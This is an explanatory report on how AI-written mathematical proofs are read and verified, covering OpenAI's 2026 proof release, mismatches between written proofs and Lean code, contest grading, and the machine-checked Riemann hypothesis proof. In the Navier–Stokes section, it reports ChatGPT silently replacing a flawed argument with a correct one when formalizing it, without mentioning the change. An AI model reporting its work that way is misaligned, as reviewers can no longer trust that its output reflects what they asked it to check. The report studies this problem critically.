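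One theorem states that n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 is always a perfect square. The proof multiplies the outer factors to get p = n² + 3n and the inner factors to get p + 2, so the expression is p(p + 2) + 1 = (p + 1)². One question was how the theorem could be generalized. A student who had used the interactive system explained that the gaps between the numbers could change if the added constant changed too. A student who had used the chatbot also noticed the constant difference between the two products but kept the "+ 1". Both had learned to pair the factors, but only the first understood that the added constant depends on the gap. With gaps of 2, for example, 1 × 3 × 5 × 7 + 1 = 106, which is not a square, but adding 16 instead of 1 gives 121 = 11².

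Students did about equally well with both tools at putting the scrambled steps of a proof back in order. They placed 93% of pairs of steps in the right order after using the interactive system and 95% after using the chatbot. This task seems to test a different kind of comprehension from explaining what an assumption is for.

An even smaller study had similar results for school geometry. Harriman, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Ender*, tested 12 secondary school students with a system that marks up the diagram as a proof proceeds and draws arrows between dependent steps. In one faulty proof, the writer claims that two triangles are congruent without stating that they share a side, and the system marks the missing condition with a red question mark. Students who used the system were significantly better at finding and correcting errors than those who used a conventional digital display.

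Both studies tested ways of presenting a proof, not how well an AI system had written it. No published experiment seems to have tested readers' comprehension in this way using complete AI-written proofs of university-level or research-level theorems. For research results, the evidence comes mostly from experts who check validity. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) examined published assessments of ten OpenAI results and found no confirmed substantive error that remained, but warns that these assessments don't show that human reviewers have independently reconstructed every written proof.

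Comprehension tests will be harder to run on long machine-generated proofs, which can take days to read and may have very few qualified readers. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) reports the mathematician Terence Tao's observation that AI agents tend to write much longer proofs than people do. It also questions in what sense mathematicians as a group can know a result that none of them has read.

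### Feeling that one understands

Asking readers whether they understood a proof is easier than testing them, but their impressions can differ from their test results. Kambhamettu and colleagues give an example that predates current AI systems. Students liked "e-Proofs", which were narrated proofs with visual annotations linking each statement to its premises, but their measured comprehension did not improve.

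Before seeing the questions, students in the study of explorable proofs rated how successful they felt. After using the chatbot, they rated themselves 5.3 out of 7 and then earned 56% of the available marks. After using the interactive system, they rated themselves 6.1 and earned 86%. The ratings favoured the same system as the marks, but by much less. The two scales aren't directly comparable, so this doesn't prove that the chatbot users were overconfident, but anyone relying on the ratings alone would have missed most of the difference in what the students had learned.

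A false feeling of understanding is more dangerous when the proof is wrong. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations could make people more confident in wrong AI answers, even when the explanations added no useful information. The undergraduates who judged student-written proofs for Selden and Selden were also easily misled by surface features. Neither study used long AI-written proofs, so it is not known how often such proofs give readers this false feeling.

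An experiment could have readers study either a valid AI-written proof or a copy with one planted error, rate how well they understood it, and then answer questions about it. If both groups gave similar ratings but those given the flawed copy rarely found the error, readers' feeling of understanding would be a poor guide to validity. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* recommends recording each reader's level of study and mathematical tradition when comparing proof quality, and the same information would be useful here.

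Researchers could also ask people to think aloud as they read. In the 1980s, Letovsky studied programmers by transcribing what they said while they worked on unfamiliar code (*Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, 2026). Similar transcripts of people reading a faulty proof could show whether they checked the false step and missed the error, or stopped checking before they reached it.

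## OpenAI's October 2026 release: written proofs and their Lean code

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all written by a model it had not released. In June, First Proof's referees had up to a day and a half to review each solution. At that rate, reading all 722 manuscripts once would take more than 1,000 days of expert time. About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, so a computer could do part of the checking, but how much the code establishes depends on how closely it matches the manuscript.

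### The release and its corrections

According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems it published and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

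One paper, 199 pages long, concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. The paper proves that none has a real part above 7/8, whereas earlier mathematicians could rule out only a narrowing sliver of the possible region. (A machine-checked proof of the full hypothesis followed in November.)

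OpenAI warned in its repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", as quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026), a guide to the results in computer science and related fields. Less than a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on.

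OpenAI also revised 14 other papers. The changes included repairs to proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and an updated citation, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). A spokesperson said the company would try to correct errors promptly and would withdraw any paper it could not repair. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in research mathematics.

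In mid-November the number of withdrawals was still three, or 0.4% of the papers. That figure reflects only the errors people had found, and few of the papers had probably been read thoroughly by then. Some of the papers also depend on others, so an error in one can invalidate the proof in another. One example is a 62-page claimed proof that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in rational numbers. It uses two other new results from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either of them by October 10. Checking all 62 pages would therefore not be enough to establish that the theorem was true.

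### Papers that experts found hard to read

Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' first impressions. Henry Wilton, who cared about more than a dozen of the problems, had only glanced at the papers but thought the write-ups varied "wildly in quality". He expected checking and digesting the proofs in his area to take months. Roman Sauer recognized one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two very different problems and called both solutions deeply creative. His familiarity with the technique made him unusually well placed to spot the main idea.

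Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) write in *oai-math-revised* that the papers can be hard to understand and have incomplete citations. First Proof's referees made the same complaints about other AI-written proofs. Rachel Ward, who helps lead First Proof, is also one of the four mathematicians behind *oai-math-revised*. The four have invited students, professors and enthusiasts to rewrite the papers, and are recruiting reviewers for each field.

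An AI system may be able to do some of this work. A post by theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a blogger who considered most of the papers, and perhaps all of them, hard to read even for experts. According to the blogger, Lance Fortnow asked Anthropic's Claude for a better-written version of the paper on the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to many optimization problems, and Claude produced one. The blogger asks why OpenAI had not done the same.

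If the new version is clearer, part of the difficulty came from the writing rather than the mathematics. The example also fits Kim and Lee's finding that one model can solve a problem and another can explain the solution. But it is a single anecdote, with no test of what readers learned from either version. The new text would also need to be checked separately. OpenAI has promised better exposition and citations in future releases.

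### Does the Lean statement match the paper?

Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who runs the Xena blog, proposes four questions to ask before accepting that Lean has confirmed a paper, especially if an AI system wrote the code. The first is whether the formal statement matches the written one. His misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, shows how easily they can differ. In Lean's notation, where ∀ means "for all" and ℕ is the set of natural numbers, it amounts to this:

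```
∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n
```

Requiring x and y to be positive repairs it:

```
∀ x y z n : ℕ, x > 0 → y > 0 → n ≥ 3 → x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n
```

There is no need for a condition on z, because the sum of two positive numbers can't equal 0ⁿ.

Someone trying to prove the first version would eventually discover the mistake, but someone trying to disprove it might not. The equation 0³ + 0³ = 0³ disproves the first version, and Lean would accept the disproof even though the real theorem is true. Any claimed counterexample to a conjecture carries the same risk, and Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 results.

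Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's release, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard considers the corollary an impressive result in its own right, and points out that OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem. He suspects that the company published while some of the formalizations were still incomplete.

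The other 252 or so may not have passed. According to Leech and colleagues, 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof, but as of October 10 nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Buzzard wrote that nobody had yet applied his tests systematically, although he had no reason to expect failures.

The work needed to check a formal statement varies enormously. The statement of the result about the zeta function takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's existing definition of the function, so an expert can check it quickly. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The AI company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Checking its statement requires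 reading about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who had checked all the definitions that matter.

For that theorem, he thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. A mistake in one of the definitions would probably have made the classification false, and therefore impossible to prove. This reasoning works less well for a statement that is accidentally too weak.

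AI systems cannot yet reliably compare the statements. Bastounis and colleagues describe a project in which Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. Meta used AI systems for most of the checks on whether the translations were faithful. It reported formalizing 56% of the target statements in one book, but a Lean user who looked through them could not find one without a fatal error. Another user found that, in algebraic geometry, the system had apparently proved only results already in Mathlib.

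### Compilation, axioms and kernels

Buzzard's second question is whether the code compiles. Checking this should be routine, but it can take a lot of hardware. When Anthropic asked him to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled there. He ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete files.

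His other two questions are whether the proof uses only the axioms it is supposed to and whether a second kernel accepts it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies all four questions to 26 Lean files behind results published on its own site. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean. Eight theorems now depended on an axiom that the site had not listed, but this was harmless because it was one of Lean's three standard axioms. It had appeared because the new version proved a basic fact differently.

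Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the site were stronger than what the files proved, a mismatch that running more kernels could not have revealed.

A second kernel doesn't always catch the first kernel's errors. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar produced a formal "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, and an independent checker called Nanoda accepted it too. (The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd.) Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

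The consistency proof for one of the kernels that Lean's developers added in October addresses this problem more directly. However, it assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, and it does not rule out bugs in the compiler that turns the kernel into a working program. To guard against such bugs, de Moura explains, the team had AI translate the kernel into Rust, another programming language, and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. The two versions use different compilers, which are very unlikely to share a bug.

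### The Navier–Stokes mismatch

A paper could pass all four of Buzzard's tests and still contain a bad written proof, because the tests concern only the theorem and the code. Bastounis and colleagues examined this problem in OpenAI's most prominent result, announced a month before the October release.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's paper argues that solutions can "blow up", meaning that an initially smooth flow develops a singularity in finite time. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, and Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, lists it among formalized theorems. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) noted that mathematicians had begun to use Lean to claim a theorem before writing it up in an explainable way. This reverses the order that De Millo and Lipton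 defended in the 1970s, in which people come to trust a theorem by reading and discussing its proof.

According to Bastounis and colleagues, an AI system usually turns a written proof into Lean by starting with a correct formal statement and using the written proof as a guide. It writes code and revises it until Lean accepts it. Nothing in this procedure rewards the system for preserving the original argument. If the written proof is wrong, the system has to depart from it to succeed.

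They demonstrate this with the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, a "proof" that factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong, since at x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1. The correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), makes the result obvious. When they asked ChatGPT to write their argument in Lean, it used the correct factorization without mentioning the change, and the code compiled.

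A correct proof can also change when it is translated into Lean. For a symmetric matrix A, the sum of the diagonal entries of A² is never negative. The researchers' proof changed coordinates to make A diagonal and added up the squares of the diagonal entries. ChatGPT's Lean version skipped the change of coordinates and added up the squares of all the original entries. Both proofs are valid, but a mistake in the written proof's change of coordinates would not have affected the code.

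In the Navier–Stokes paper, Bastounis and colleagues found a mismatch at Lemma 8.6. The lemma concerns smooth functions F of two variables, y₁ and y₂, that repeat with period 1 in each direction and have an average value of zero. Let N be the operation that combines the two first derivatives of a function as

> N = (√2 − 1) ∂/∂y₁ + ∂/∂y₂

N⁻¹F then means the unique function with average zero that N turns into F. Write ‖G‖ᵣ for the largest absolute value reached by G or any of its derivatives up to order r. The paper and the Lean code give different bounds:

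> Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
>
> Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Kₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here m is any whole number from 0 up, and the constants Cₘ and Kₘ do not depend on F. The paper's bound on the solution uses four extra derivatives of F, while the Lean bound uses five. If F is a simple wave that repeats 1,000 times across the square, each derivative multiplies its size by 2π × 1,000. Apart from the constants, the Lean bound is then about 6,300 times weaker.

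The written proof and the Lean code both split F into waves and add up the contributions from all frequencies, but the Lean code uses a sum that requires one more derivative. Undoing N means dividing each wave by a number that may be very small, which can increase the contribution of a wave with frequency k by a factor of up to about k. With four extra derivatives, that contribution still shrinks at least as fast as 1/k³. In two dimensions the number of waves near frequency k grows in proportion to k, so together they contribute at most about 1/k², and the total is finite. The Lean code instead uses a sum whose terms shrink like 1/k⁴, which requires a fifth derivative.

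Another mismatch goes further. To show that the equations have only one solution of a certain kind, the paper takes two solutions and tries to prove that their difference is zero. In one step it bounds a quantity P that involves the difference in pressure across a region of radius R. Let B measure the size of the difference in velocity in that region, and let A measure how steeply it varies. The two bounds are:

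> Paper: |P| ≤ (C/R) [(B + 1)B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4) B^(3/4)]
>
> Lean: |P| ≤ C [(B^(1/2) + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4) B^(3/4)]

The last terms agree once the paper's bracket is multiplied out, but the Lean bound also depends on A. The paper bounds B above in terms of A, but not A in terms of B, so its inequality can't be used to remove A from the Lean bound and recover the paper's. The paper's proof cites a published theorem about Riesz transforms, the operators it uses to express the pressure in terms of the velocity. The Lean proof avoids that theorem by moving to a setting where the necessary fact is easier to prove, which introduces A. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment, while the paper's version allows exceptional moments.

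Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. Neither mismatch gives any reason to think it is wrong, and both of the paper's bounds may be true. But the mismatches remove one reason to think the written proof is right. The Lean code would still have compiled if the paper had misquoted the theorem about Riesz transforms, as ChatGPT misquoted a theorem in First Proof's second batch.

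In its repository, OpenAI describes the code as "formalizations of the results presented in" the Navier–Stokes paper and a related one. This is consistent with everything Bastounis and colleagues found if "results" means the main theorems, but a reader could easily take it to include the lemmas and arguments too.

An obvious remedy is to translate the Lean proof back into ordinary mathematical prose. Bastounis and colleagues object that someone would still have to check that the new text matches the code and that its reasoning matches the original paper's. The second check matters only for validating the original paper. A reader who just wants a correct written proof could use the new text alone, provided that it matches the code.

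### A theorem about faithful translation

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem". Their argument starts with a textbook that lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients. For one of them, p(n, x₁, …, xₖ), the textbook defines N as the smallest natural number n for which p = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. It then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

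The identity holds for any number r, but r may not exist. For example, the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n has a solution for every n, namely x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so no n qualifies as N and r is undefined. This problem can go unnoticed in Lean, because a standard function for finding the smallest member of a set returns 0 if the set is empty. That would give N = 0 and r = 1, and the identity would compile even though the textbook's r is undefined.

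According to their theorem, if the polynomials have at least nine variables besides n, no algorithm can correctly decide for every polynomial on the list whether N exists. This holds even if the algorithm has an oracle for the halting problem, which would tell it whether any given program ever stops. More complicated definitions of N make the question harder, with no upper limit on the difficulty.

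Applying this theorem to translation requires several assumptions. The AI system must be an algorithm that always answers, either with a faithful translation or with a statement that none is possible. It must be right about every item in an infinite family of cases. A translation must count as unfaithful if it gives meaning to a term that has none in the original.

The theorem doesn't apply if the first requirement is relaxed so that the translator can sometimes answer "I don't know". The translator could also state the textbook's hidden assumption, translating the remark as "if N exists, then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1". That is a reasonable reading, and it doesn't require anyone to find out whether N exists. The theorem rules out a perfect translator for all possible texts under strict rules, but it doesn't show that any particular paper is impossible to translate. The two Navier–Stokes mismatches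 arose because the AI system could succeed without following the text, not because of undecidable problems.

### Separate grades for prose and code

The Ramanujan Challenge provides some evidence on how often a written proof and its code differ in quality. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes ten problems about formulas for constants such as π and e. The organizers had unpublished proofs for eight, and the other two were open conjectures. Anyone could enter between July and August 2026, and most or all entrants used AI. They sent 228 submissions, with 4,802 pages of written proofs and over a million lines of code.

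Reviewers gave the written proof and the code separate verdicts of correct, partial or major issues. A correct written proof had to contain every necessary step, except those that follow easily by standard methods. Correct Lean code had to compile, define the problem properly and leave nothing unproved. Instead of Lean, some entrants used computer algebra software, which manipulates formulas exactly but doesn't check a proof from its axioms. To count as correct, that code had to reproduce every step of a proof, and none of it did.

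The table shows the verdicts on 137 submissions for the eight main problems, without superseded versions:

| | Correct | Partial | Major issues | None submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written proof | 54 | 30 | 53 | 0 |
| Code | 25 | 65 | 30 | 17 |

Sorani and colleagues report that 18% of the submissions had correct formal proofs and a further 29% had only a correct written proof. From these figures, about 40 of the 54 correct written proofs had no correct Lean code with them. About 11 of the roughly 25 correct Lean proofs had written versions that were incomplete or seriously flawed, so correct code in this contest was far from a guarantee of a correct written proof.

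Incomplete Lean code was a sign that the written proof was probably wrong. Only 11% of written proofs whose Lean code contained `sorry`, `axiom` or similar commands were correct, compared with 49% of those whose code had none. Of the submissions that offered only numerical checks, 6% were correct. Entrants chose their own tools, so these gaps may reflect differences between entrants more than the effect of the tools.

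Buzzard's first test mattered here too. Four submissions for one of the open conjectures included Lean code. One had a complete and correct formal proof, but two did not properly state the theorem they were meant to prove.

The verdicts are somewhat uncertain, because only one person evaluated each part of a submission and the reviewers used AI summaries and assistants. A written proof marked "partial" may also have had a gap that the Lean code filled, though a reader of the written proof would still encounter the gap.

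Sorani and colleagues then tested whether a more structured procedure would help LLM judges reproduce the reviewers' verdicts. A program first runs the code and looks for unproved assumptions. One AI agent summarizes the written proof and another summarizes the code, and neither sees the other's material. A third agent compares the summaries and lists any conflicts. A judge then uses all of this to reach its verdicts.

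For code, three small models using this procedure agreed with the reviewers 63.3% of the time. Without it, they agreed 54.2% of the time, no better than if they had rated all the code partial. For written proofs, agreement fell slightly with the procedure, from 66.2% to 63.3%. The judges passed fewer flawed proofs but downgraded 35.8% of correct ones, up from 28.4%. The researchers did not test the steps separately, so it is unclear whether comparing the prose with the code helped.

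## The Riemann hypothesis: a machine-checked proof released without an explanation

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files. Looking through it at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 600 days. Alpöge published a four-page note with the code, but no paper. Torres (2026) points out in *No. 035* of the newsletter The Hallway Track that because there is no written proof to compare with the code, the release cannot have the kind of mismatch that Bastounis and colleagues found in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. Mathematicians could trust the theorem within about a day, although they could hardly read the argument.

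### What the hypothesis states

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which Dunn (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, introduces as a sum over all the whole numbers:

> ζ(s) = 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

At s = 2 the total is π²/6, or about 1.645. Euler noticed that multiplying the factors 1/(1 − p⁻ˢ), one for each prime p, gives the same total, so facts about ζ carry information about the primes. The product equals the sum because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way.

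Mathematicians extend ζ to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part and can be drawn as points in a plane. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are called the trivial zeros. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that all the other zeros lie on the vertical line where the real part is 1/2. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that this puts the tightest possible limit on the difference between the actual and expected number of primes up to a given size.

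Alpöge and Claude also proved a generalized form of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. These functions are related to ζ and give information about, for example, how many primes end in each of the digits 1, 3, 7 and 9.

### The strategy

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online atlas, divides the argument into 14 components and three main stages. The first stage is about sums over powers of primes. The simplest is

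> G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y

Here n runs over the whole numbers up to y, and γ is a constant, about 0.577. Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. The terms after the sum subtract its expected size. At y = 10, for example, the sum is about 9.11 and its expected size is 7.25, so G is about 1.86.

Each nontrivial zero of ζ adds a wave to G. If the zero has real part b, the wave's height grows in proportion to yᵇ. Zeros on Riemann's line therefore add waves that grow like the square root of y, while a zero with real part 0.6 would add a wave that grows faster. Showing that G never rises much faster than the square root of y would rule out such a zero.

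The proof establishes an upper limit of this kind for certain combinations of sums like G. The limit holds over ranges from Y to Y^(3/2), such as from a million to a billion, and Y can be as large as one likes. The proof doesn't need the limit to hold everywhere. In the second stage, it shows that a zero to the right of the line would break the limit somewhere in such a range once Y is large enough.

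The last stage uses a symmetry. If s is a nontrivial zero, so is 1 − s, which means a zero with real part 0.4 would have a partner with real part 0.6. Since no nontrivial zeros lie to the right of the line, none lie to the left.

The second and third stages use fairly familiar mathematics, and nearly all the difficulty is in proving the upper limit. The proof does this with long chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum up to x, the chain has about √x links, or roughly a thousand when x is a million. According to Torres, Terence Tao's first impression was that the argument draws on much of the Langlands program, a vast network of connections between number theory and other fields. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that the proof uses most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

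### Which doubts the checks removed

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded the results of a series of checks on the day of the release. Each removes a different doubt:

| Check | Result | Doubt it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Compile every file | No errors | Some of the code might be broken or missing |
| List the axioms used | Only Lean's three standard axioms | The proof might assume something unproved |
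| Compare Mathlib's files with the official copies | Identical, byte for byte | Someone might have changed a definition, such as that of ζ |
| Replay every file through Lean's kernel | No rejections | A result might have got into the compiled files without passing the kernel |
| Run other kernels | Three accepted the proof | Lean's own kernel might have a bug |
| Match the statements | All five theorems match a separate file that imports only Mathlib | The code might prove a different theorem with the same name |

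Two of Sutherland's runs were still unfinished that evening. One of them used Lean's own kernel to check an exported copy of the whole proof. The exported copy is plain data, so malicious code hidden in the Lean files could not interfere with the checkers. The kernel had accepted the copy by the next day, when the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in the proof.

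Agreement among ordinary kernels is not conclusive, since two of them accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July. The strongest evidence comes from con-leche, a checker Breitner had just created, and its Rust translation, con-ron. The formal proofs behind these two checkers also answer the worry that Lean's logic itself might be flawed.

The version of con-leche that came with Lean could not check the proof because it didn't support one kind of definition in the code. Sutherland used a newer version, which accepted all 1,468,418 definitions and theorems in just over three minutes on a powerful machine.

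Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, independently repeated most of them, also using Claude Code. An AI system from the company that produced the proof therefore helped with both sets of checks. The checkers are ordinary programs that return the same result whoever runs them, which makes this overlap less important. Dozens of people also compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.

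### Reading the statement

People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. This is easier because the statement is very short and was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. In words, it is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* removes each condition in turn to show what it does. Without the exclusion of negative even numbers, the statement would be false, because ζ(−2) = 0.

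The condition that s is not 1 is there because ζ has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere. The formal version of the hypothesis that David Loeffler first announced lacked this condition, and Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If Lean's value at 1 had been 0, that version would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. Mathlib's construction happens to give about −0.977, so the condition makes no difference.

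The release has its own statements for L-functions, which need more care. For example, some L-functions have infinitely many zeros with real part 0, so two of the statements cover only real parts strictly between 0 and 1. The definitions, the five theorems and the list of axioms still take only 24 lines.

### Why Alpöge published only code

Alpöge at first said that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, and that posting a "massive unreadable travesty of 'slop'" would be wrong. Three days later he admitted that the number was a joke, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The real length was about 60,000 pages. He explained that he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, so he hadn't limited the length of the Lean code, and he guessed that most of it was unnecessary.

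He also acknowledged that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics. His note describes some of the main ideas, but for the parts in which Claude was the expert, he mostly paraphrased an AI-written summary and warned that it might make no sense. He felt he could not wait any longer to announce the result, but promised to study the proof and write it up properly. He expected others to find much shorter arguments soon.

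The mathematician Brian Conrad told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that Alpöge did not fully understand. Persiflage (2026), a mathematician who tells students that understanding is the goal, disagrees in the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH*. In the past, a proof could exist only if its author understood it, but Persiflage argues that this is no longer true, and asks whether Alpöge should have thrown this one away. Persiflage compares the discovery to finding a book that contains a proof and taking it off the shelf so that everyone can try to read it. After a reader objected, Persiflage agreed that the comparison wrongly suggests Alpöge played no active part.

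Another reader pointed out that mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups even though nobody understands the whole proof. The comparison is only partly fair, because people wrote that proof and each understood their own contribution. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis contained long stretches of code that perhaps nobody had understood when Alpöge released them.

Landymore reports a broader complaint that AI companies publish dramatic results without editing them and leave mathematicians the tedious work of verifying them. In this case, computers did most of the verification, but Alpöge left the explanation to others.

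On the same day, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that claims to prove the generalized hypothesis without using AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Persiflage is skeptical of the draft but doesn't take such reports at face value, because ChatGPT often raises serious objections to errors that are easy to fix. Masullo's draft is in ordinary mathematical language, so specialists can start discussing its ideas immediately, but they have no quick way to check whether it is valid.

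### Maps of the code

The original code contains almost no guidance for readers. According to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, only one of its files has any comments.

The illustrated atlas gives an overview of the argument, linking each step to the relevant Lean code and marking which parts the project has checked separately. One of these checks assumes the difficult upper limit and confirms that both hypotheses follow from it, so a mathematician can study the later stages without reading the rest. For the upper limit itself, the atlas lists the main tools and shows where to find them in the code, but it does not explain why they work together.

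*The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* is an interactive map with a rectangle for every file. It shows that just two files state the five theorems and prove them by citing results from the other 175,185. It also colours each file by field of mathematics, but a program assigned the fields, and its labels matched a language model's reading of the same files only about half the time. The map helps readers navigate the proof but explains little of the reasoning inside the files.

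### Rubinstein's thirteen hypotheses

Rubinstein's draft is the first attempt at a long written account. A 164-page version appeared the day after the release, and a 265-page version followed a day later. Rubinstein wrote it with Claude and two other AI tools, in the style of classical analytic number theory. It covers only the Riemann zeta function, so readers do not need the extra machinery for L-functions.

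The draft deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, together with two estimates that Rubinstein proves from published theorems. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses in classical terms but proves none of them outright, so the inequality itself remains unproved in the draft.

The draft explains why the main inequality is enough and states exactly which facts would establish it. The second version also works through the simplest case of the construction in full, which may be the best place for a newcomer to see how the objects behave. The draft doesn't yet explain why the thirteen hypotheses are true.

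The Lean proof leaves no real doubt about the theorem, but it doesn't guarantee that all thirteen hypotheses are true as Rubinstein words them. Someone has to match each one to a result in the code or prove it separately. Errors could enter in translating the code into prose, which is the reverse of the translation problem in OpenAI's papers. Rubinstein calls the draft a work in progress and lists what remains to be written.

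### A much shorter proof

Volunteers on a project called rh-trim tried to shrink the code. They found that the final argument made up 6.6% of the development. The rest built the tools that the argument needed, many of them established theories that nobody had yet put into Lean. Removing everything that the main theorems did not use shortened the proof by at most 8%, and the reduced version never compiled.

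On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two rewritten versions, with all the code and documentation by Claude. Jay gives their sizes:

| Edition | Lines of code | Total lines | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 17.4 million | about 175,000 |
| Readable | 300,000 | 477,000 | about 800 |
| Compact | 76,000 | 113,000 | about 800 |

Sernau replaced defined terms with their full definitions, which produced one long, flat proof. He then looked for simplifications and packed the result back into definitions. This exposed repetition that had been hidden because the related steps were in different files. Some parts needed new arguments, one of which removed the material related to Vandiver's conjecture in number theory.

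Since these are new proofs, the checks on the original do not cover them. Rubinstein tested the compact edition and Sutherland tested both. In Rubinstein's test, all the files compiled, the theorems used only the standard axioms, and six kernels accepted the proof. The editions use different versions of Mathlib. The statements and the top-level definitions behind them are identical, but Artificial Wasteland quotes Sutherland as saying that nobody has formally checked that the two versions are equivalent. Each edition still proves the hypothesis as its own version of Mathlib defines it.

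### Is the shorter proof easier to understand?

The shorter editions are easier to use. The original took 21 hours to compile on a high-end cloud machine, while the compact edition takes one or two hours on a computer with 12 processor cores and 24 gigabytes of memory. Many more people can therefore change a step and see what breaks. The original also had no licence, while Sernau's editions have one that lets anyone modify and share them.

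But the edition meant for readers has about four times as much code as the compact one, so Sernau's team evidently did not mind the extra length. Some ways of shortening Lean code make it less informative. In the proof that 6 divides n³ − n, for example, the command `decide` can make Lean check all six remainders, which replaces six calculations with one word but hides them from the reader. In five files of the original Riemann proof, commands of this kind require so much computation that one of the checkers stopped and needed a higher limit.

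Other cuts make a proof easier to learn. Readers of Sernau's editions no longer have to follow the arguments about Vandiver's conjecture, which would help them even if the new argument were just as long. The number of separate ideas in a proof and the background each requires are probably better guides to its difficulty than the number of lines.

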